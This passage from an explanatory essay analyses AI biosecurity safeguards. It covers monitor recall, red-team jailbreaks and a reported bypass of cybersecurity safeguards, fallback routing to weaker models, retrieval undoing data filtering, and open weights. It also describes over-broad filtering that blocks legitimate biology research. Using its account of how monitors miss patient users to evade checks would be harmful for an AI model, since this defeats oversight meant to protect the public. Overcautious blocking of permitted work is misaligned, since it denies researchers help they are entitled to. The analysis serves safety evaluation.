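| Safeguard | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own training | Prompts by testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 87.9% safe |
| The model's own training | High-risk and borderline prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% safe |
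| Topic classifier | A representative mix of traffic | Recall 96.0%, precision 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Earlier misses and borderline cases | Recall 83.8%, precision 64.7% |

About 263 of every 1,000 items that the topic classifier passes on are not about biology. These errors matter little, since the second stage checks the items and they only use extra computing time. The monitor's errors are more serious. At a precision of 64.7 percent, about 353 of every 1,000 answers it flags are false alarms, and each could deny someone an answer that OpenAI's policy allows. OpenAI chose to accept this because it would rather stop some safe answers than miss dangerous ones.

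The real proportion of false alarms could be higher or lower, because it depends on how common dangerous content is. Suppose that one biology answer in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the monitor flags 83.8 percent of dangerous answers and 1 percent of harmless ones. Among 1,000 answers, it would flag on average 0.838 dangerous ones and about 10 harmless ones, so roughly 12 out of 13 flags would be false alarms. The 1 percent is invented, but anyone screening for a rare danger faces the same problem.

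The two stages do not give OpenAI two chances to catch the same answer. The system blocks an answer only if the first stage recognises the subject and the second recognises the danger, so their recalls multiply:

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804

On these figures, the combined check would miss about 19.6 percent of hard cases. The first stage saves computing time but causes a few extra misses.

Refusal training does provide a second chance, because a dangerous answer has to get past both the model's own training and the check. The model failed on 12.1 percent of the expert testers' prompts. If its failures were independent of the check's, the share of hard cases that got through everything would be

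0.121 × 0.196 ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 percent.

This is only an illustration, because the three rates come from different test sets. OpenAI built the monitor's set partly from examples that had got past an earlier version, so 83.8 percent may understate its usual performance. The failures are also unlikely to be independent, because a request that seems harmless enough to get past the model may get past the monitor for the same reason. The share of requests that get through could range from zero, if none get past both the model and the check, to 12.1 percent, if every request that gets past the model also gets past the check.

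Even 2.4 percent would not be very reassuring against a patient user. Over 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.976³⁰ ≈ 0.52, or 52 percent.

This is why account bans matter. If each failed attempt carried a 10 percent chance of a ban, a person with one account would get an answer through before the ban only about 20 percent of the time, however long they kept trying:

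0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.976 × 0.1) ≈ 0.20

The ban rate is invented. But one answer is seldom enough to cause serious harm, and if each question carries a modest chance of detection, the overall chance of being caught grows over weeks or months of questions.

#### What the testers found

Before the launch, OpenAI asked 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety to attack an early version of the full system. They sent in 179 submissions, 25 of which showed the agent being too cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal thresholds for biological risk. In each of these cases, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

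The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. OpenAI had given the institute the monitor's reasoning and the text of the policy, which an ordinary attacker would not have. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial weaknesses. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested, but warned that the safeguards relied heavily on one kind of monitoring.

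OpenAI also sent two days of the testers' traffic to its enforcement team. The team's systems flagged every active tester for human review, and the reviewers banned all of them. The testers were trying hard to get dangerous content, however, and a patient user would be harder to notice.

In another test, OpenAI gave novices two one-hour quizzes on creating biological threats. The participants had backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. For one quiz they had search engines and other ordinary resources, and for the other they could also use ChatGPT agent with its safeguards on. On the first of the two subjects, the average score was 50.5 percent with the agent and 44.7 percent without. On the second, it was 36.9 percent with the agent and 37.8 percent without.

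OpenAI tested whether the agent's effect exceeded a threshold it had set in advance for a large effect, and found no significant evidence that it did. A study that was too small could produce the same result, but the P values were 0.95 and 0.99, so testing whether the effect was below the threshold would have given about 0.05 and 0.01. That is fairly good evidence against a large effect. A smaller one remains possible, since the scores on the first subject are compatible with a gain of up to about 15 percentage points.

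The test is less convincing on slow misuse. OpenAI cited it as a reason to think that people could not gradually assemble dangerous knowledge from answers that each looked harmless, but a one-hour quiz is weak evidence about what someone could learn over months. The test also had no group using the agent without safeguards, so we can't tell whether the safeguards prevented uplift or the model would have provided little even without them.

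### Sending risky questions to a weaker model

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. An older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests they detected instead, and users received a notice. Anthropic called this a fallback. Vetted organisations could use the less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.

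Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because it was worried about malicious groups with plenty of money and skill, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models predicted how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They outperformed models built specifically for proteins, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same ability could help cure people or harm them, and blocking a narrow set of weapons questions would not cover it.

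At launch, Fable passed nearly all biology questions to Opus. Anthropic acknowledged that this was broader than it would have liked, but thought the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. Across all subjects, fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback. The burden was very uneven, however, since a virologist might see fallbacks in nearly every session and a novelist might never see one.

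In August, Anthropic narrowed the restriction. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described the harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85 percent. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gave doctors more support with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology.

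An 85 percent drop in fallbacks is good for users, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier still catches, since a classifier that never fired would achieve a 100 percent drop. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research questions, but the announcement gave no recall figure. OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT agent look worse in some ways, but they cover both missed harmful requests and false alarms.

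The next version kept the narrower classifier. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, life-science research and development questions still went to the Opus models in September. In cybersecurity, Anthropic began to let the public model look for software flaws but not develop ways to exploit them. It expected this change to reduce interventions per session in its programming tool by about 60 percent.

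Anthropic keeps the same division for its current models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Life scientists and security teams apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, it keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days by default to look for misuse. For organisations that don't want Anthropic to keep their records, it has also been developing a system that runs the same automated monitoring on data the customer stores.

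#### How much weaker is the weaker model?

Falling back to a second model limits misuse only if that model is less dangerous or has adequate safeguards of its own. Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 in biology, but it too had reached CB-1, the lower of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds. The fallback therefore reduces help with the most advanced work, but preventing other misuse still depends on the older safeguards.

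The gap between the models can also close. On a protein design test, Anthropic reported 85.1 percent for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6 percent for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Mythos 5.1, which was available only to vetted users in September, had scored 79.1 percent. One benchmark does not measure danger, but users diverted to Opus get better answers as Opus improves, unless Anthropic also strengthens its safeguards.

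#### The withdrawal in June

Within days of the June launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide, because Amazon researchers had reported getting past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day with a stricter classifier (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

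Anthropic said that the new classifier blocked the reported behaviour more than 99 percent of the time, and that the original problem had exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models. It also admitted that the classifier would flag harmless programming work more often. The fix came within weeks, and this speed is an advantage of safeguards that run on a developer's own servers. But the episode is only indirect evidence about research assistants, because it concerned hacking, where the government had reason to worry about what the model could do as well as what it could explain.

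### What researchers lose

Broad filters most hinder the scientists whose work most resembles misuse. Anthropic gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists produce by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, which came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked everything related to pathogens and toxins would have obstructed both.

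pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported that the rerouted questions drew a swift backlash from AI researchers in June. Two months later, Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

How much diverted researchers lose is hard to measure, but it could be a lot. When Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins to attach to 12 targets, a common first step in making a drug, nearly half the designs worked in outside laboratories, compared with the usual 10 to 15 percent. They can still use Opus, so the loss is the difference between the two models, but even a modest difference could matter to a project with a limited laboratory budget.

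Let p be the probability that a particular request comes from someone dangerous, H the harm that blocking it would prevent, and C the cost of blocking it if the person is honest. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

This is nearly the same calculation as for treating a whole model as High. A fallback lowers C, because an honest user gets a slightly worse answer instead of a refusal. Vetting lowers p for the people who pass it, so the developer can answer questions from them that it would block from a stranger. Neither measure requires guessing a stranger's intentions from the wording of a question, which is the weakest part of any filter on dual-use subjects.

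On this reasoning, Anthropic's broad restriction was defensible as a temporary measure, because it covered a new model whose abilities were uncertain and honest users could still use Opus. It becomes harder to defend over time, as the harm to research accumulates and the developer learns how to restrict misuse more precisely. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, since it narrowed the classifier after two months.

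Trusted access is a better long-term answer if enough people can get it. In September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a vaccine laboratory in Kenya or Brazil could not use it. Applications also take time, and they are easier for a large company with a compliance department than for a small university group.

Vetting users does not rule out misuse. Anthropic has described checking by hand whether an organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policies and how well it protects information. It also pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for leaked login details. These checks assess the institution more than each person in it. According to Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, Anthropic published five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.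 The cases need not involve bad intentions, but they show that professional credentials do not establish what someone's work is for. OpenAI's rule against helping even trusted users with weaponisation is therefore a sensible precaution.

### Search can restore what filtering removed

Filtering the training data looks like the most thorough safeguard, because a model cannot reveal information it hasn't learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove material about dangerous biology. The models trained on filtered data performed much worse on the removed subjects, and the researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated ones.

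The filtered models also resisted relearning the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods could withstand. Refusal training, by comparison, usually wears off quickly when somebody retrains a model.

But O'Brien and colleagues also found that a filtered model could use the missing information when it was provided in context, as it would be with a search tool. Filtering is therefore a much weaker safeguard for a research assistant, which retrieves text for a model to use, than for a model that answers from memory.

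Browsing raised deep research's scores on OpenAI's biology tests by only a few points, but it would probably help a model trained on filtered data more, because that model would know less to begin with. A developer that tested such a model only with browsing off could conclude that it was safe and then sell an unsafe product with browsing on.

Filtering still has some value in a research assistant. A model with gaps in its knowledge may not know what to look for, or may not notice that a source is wrong. The developer can combine filtering with controls on retrieval, such as checks on the pages that the model opens. But those controls have to work at the moment of use, and they bring back the difficulty of telling honest requests from dangerous ones.

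### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards work only when the developer runs the model. Some developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable computers can then run a private copy. The developer's classifiers, account monitoring and bans do not cover that copy, and trusted access cannot restrict a model that anyone can download.

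The effects of refusal training and data filtering do remain in a downloaded model. A new owner can train the model further, which tends to weaken the refusals, so filtering is more durable. This makes the limitation O'Brien and colleagues found especially important, because search software is widely available and anyone who connects it to a downloaded model has a research assistant that no company supervises.

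A strict safeguard on a leading commercial model protects only to the extent that the model is better than the best open alternative. If the open model is nearly as good for a given purpose, the safeguard inconveniences honest customers and barely affects anybody else. If the open model is a year behind, the safeguard delays misuse by about a year. That delay can be valuable because defenders can use it to fix software or prepare medical countermeasures, but it has to be renewed with each generation of models.

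A developer can also lose control of abilities it never released. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the same skills. Anthropic has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude and fears that somebody could release the resulting models without adequate safeguards. In Fable 5, signs of distillation triggered a fallback, and Anthropic made distillation harder with Fable 5.1. OpenAI similarly uses access controls and monitoring to protect ChatGPT agent's weights against theft, since computer security is part of the safeguard on content when the hazard is information.

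### Who measures the safeguards

Nearly all the figures in this field come from the companies whose products they describe. OpenAI wrote the biological policy, chose the test prompts, trained the monitor and reported its recall. The numbers may still be accurate, and OpenAI published some unflattering ones. But two developers can define a safe answer differently, so their percentages are not comparable, and a company can raise its score by changing the test.

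Outside testers help, though they usually depend on the developer for access and time. Fable 5 went through more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial period. A record of no successes in 1,000 hours also leaves room for a fair number of them. If testers succeed at a constant average rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none is

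e^(−1000r)

which is still 5 percent when r is 0.003, or about one success every 330 hours. Ten thousand hours of equally skilled effort would then produce about 30. Many more people can attack a popular product after its launch than test it beforehand.

Anthropic wrote that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones take enough time and resources for it to detect them before anyone could use them widely. This aim is reasonable, but a pre-launch test cannot show whether a company has achieved it, because success depends on how quickly the company notices an attack and how much damage a single user can do in the meantime.

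The Amazon report shows the value of testers who can publish their findings or report them to somebody other than the developer. The government's later involvement also shows this, although the public knows the result mainly through Anthropic. US government researchers tested the revised safeguards, and Poireault quotes their verdict, "extraordinarily strong", from Anthropic's account. A published government report with the number of attempts and successes would be more useful.

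### Controls on materials

Some controls work whichever model a person consulted, if any. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Suppliers of hazardous chemicals can refuse suspicious buyers, and laboratories can lock up their samples and record who handles them.

In the invented four-step chain, a research assistant raised the chance of success from 0.81 percent to 3.24 percent. Suppose that better screening cuts the chance of obtaining the materials from 0.3 to 0.1:

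| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access to materials | 0.81% | 3.24% |
| Screening of materials | 0.27% | 1.08% |

With screening, the assistant still multiplies the chance of success by four, but the gain shrinks from 2.43 percentage points to 0.81. Screening also lowers the risk from people who learned what they needed from textbooks, colleagues or a downloaded model. A perfect content safeguard on one company's assistant would return its users' chance of success to 0.81 percent, but it would not lower the risk from people who got the information elsewhere.

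Voluntary DNA screening by most companies still leaves a gap, because a dangerous buyer can look for a supplier that does not check. Lists of dangerous sequences also need regular updating as biology advances. Gounder criticised the gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research, and argued that too much depends on companies such as Anthropic choosing to intervene. Screening may also fail to stop trained scientists, because their institutions may already have the materials.

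How much these controls can achieve depends on the harm. Guards and inspectors already provide most of the protection against nuclear weapons. Cybersecurity has no materials to lock up, but defenders can repair flaws and replace weak cryptography, and a repaired flaw is useless to an attacker however well an assistant explains it. A stalker needs no supplier, and the victim cannot easily change their address, so protection has to come mostly from limiting what websites publish about people and what the assistant will compile.
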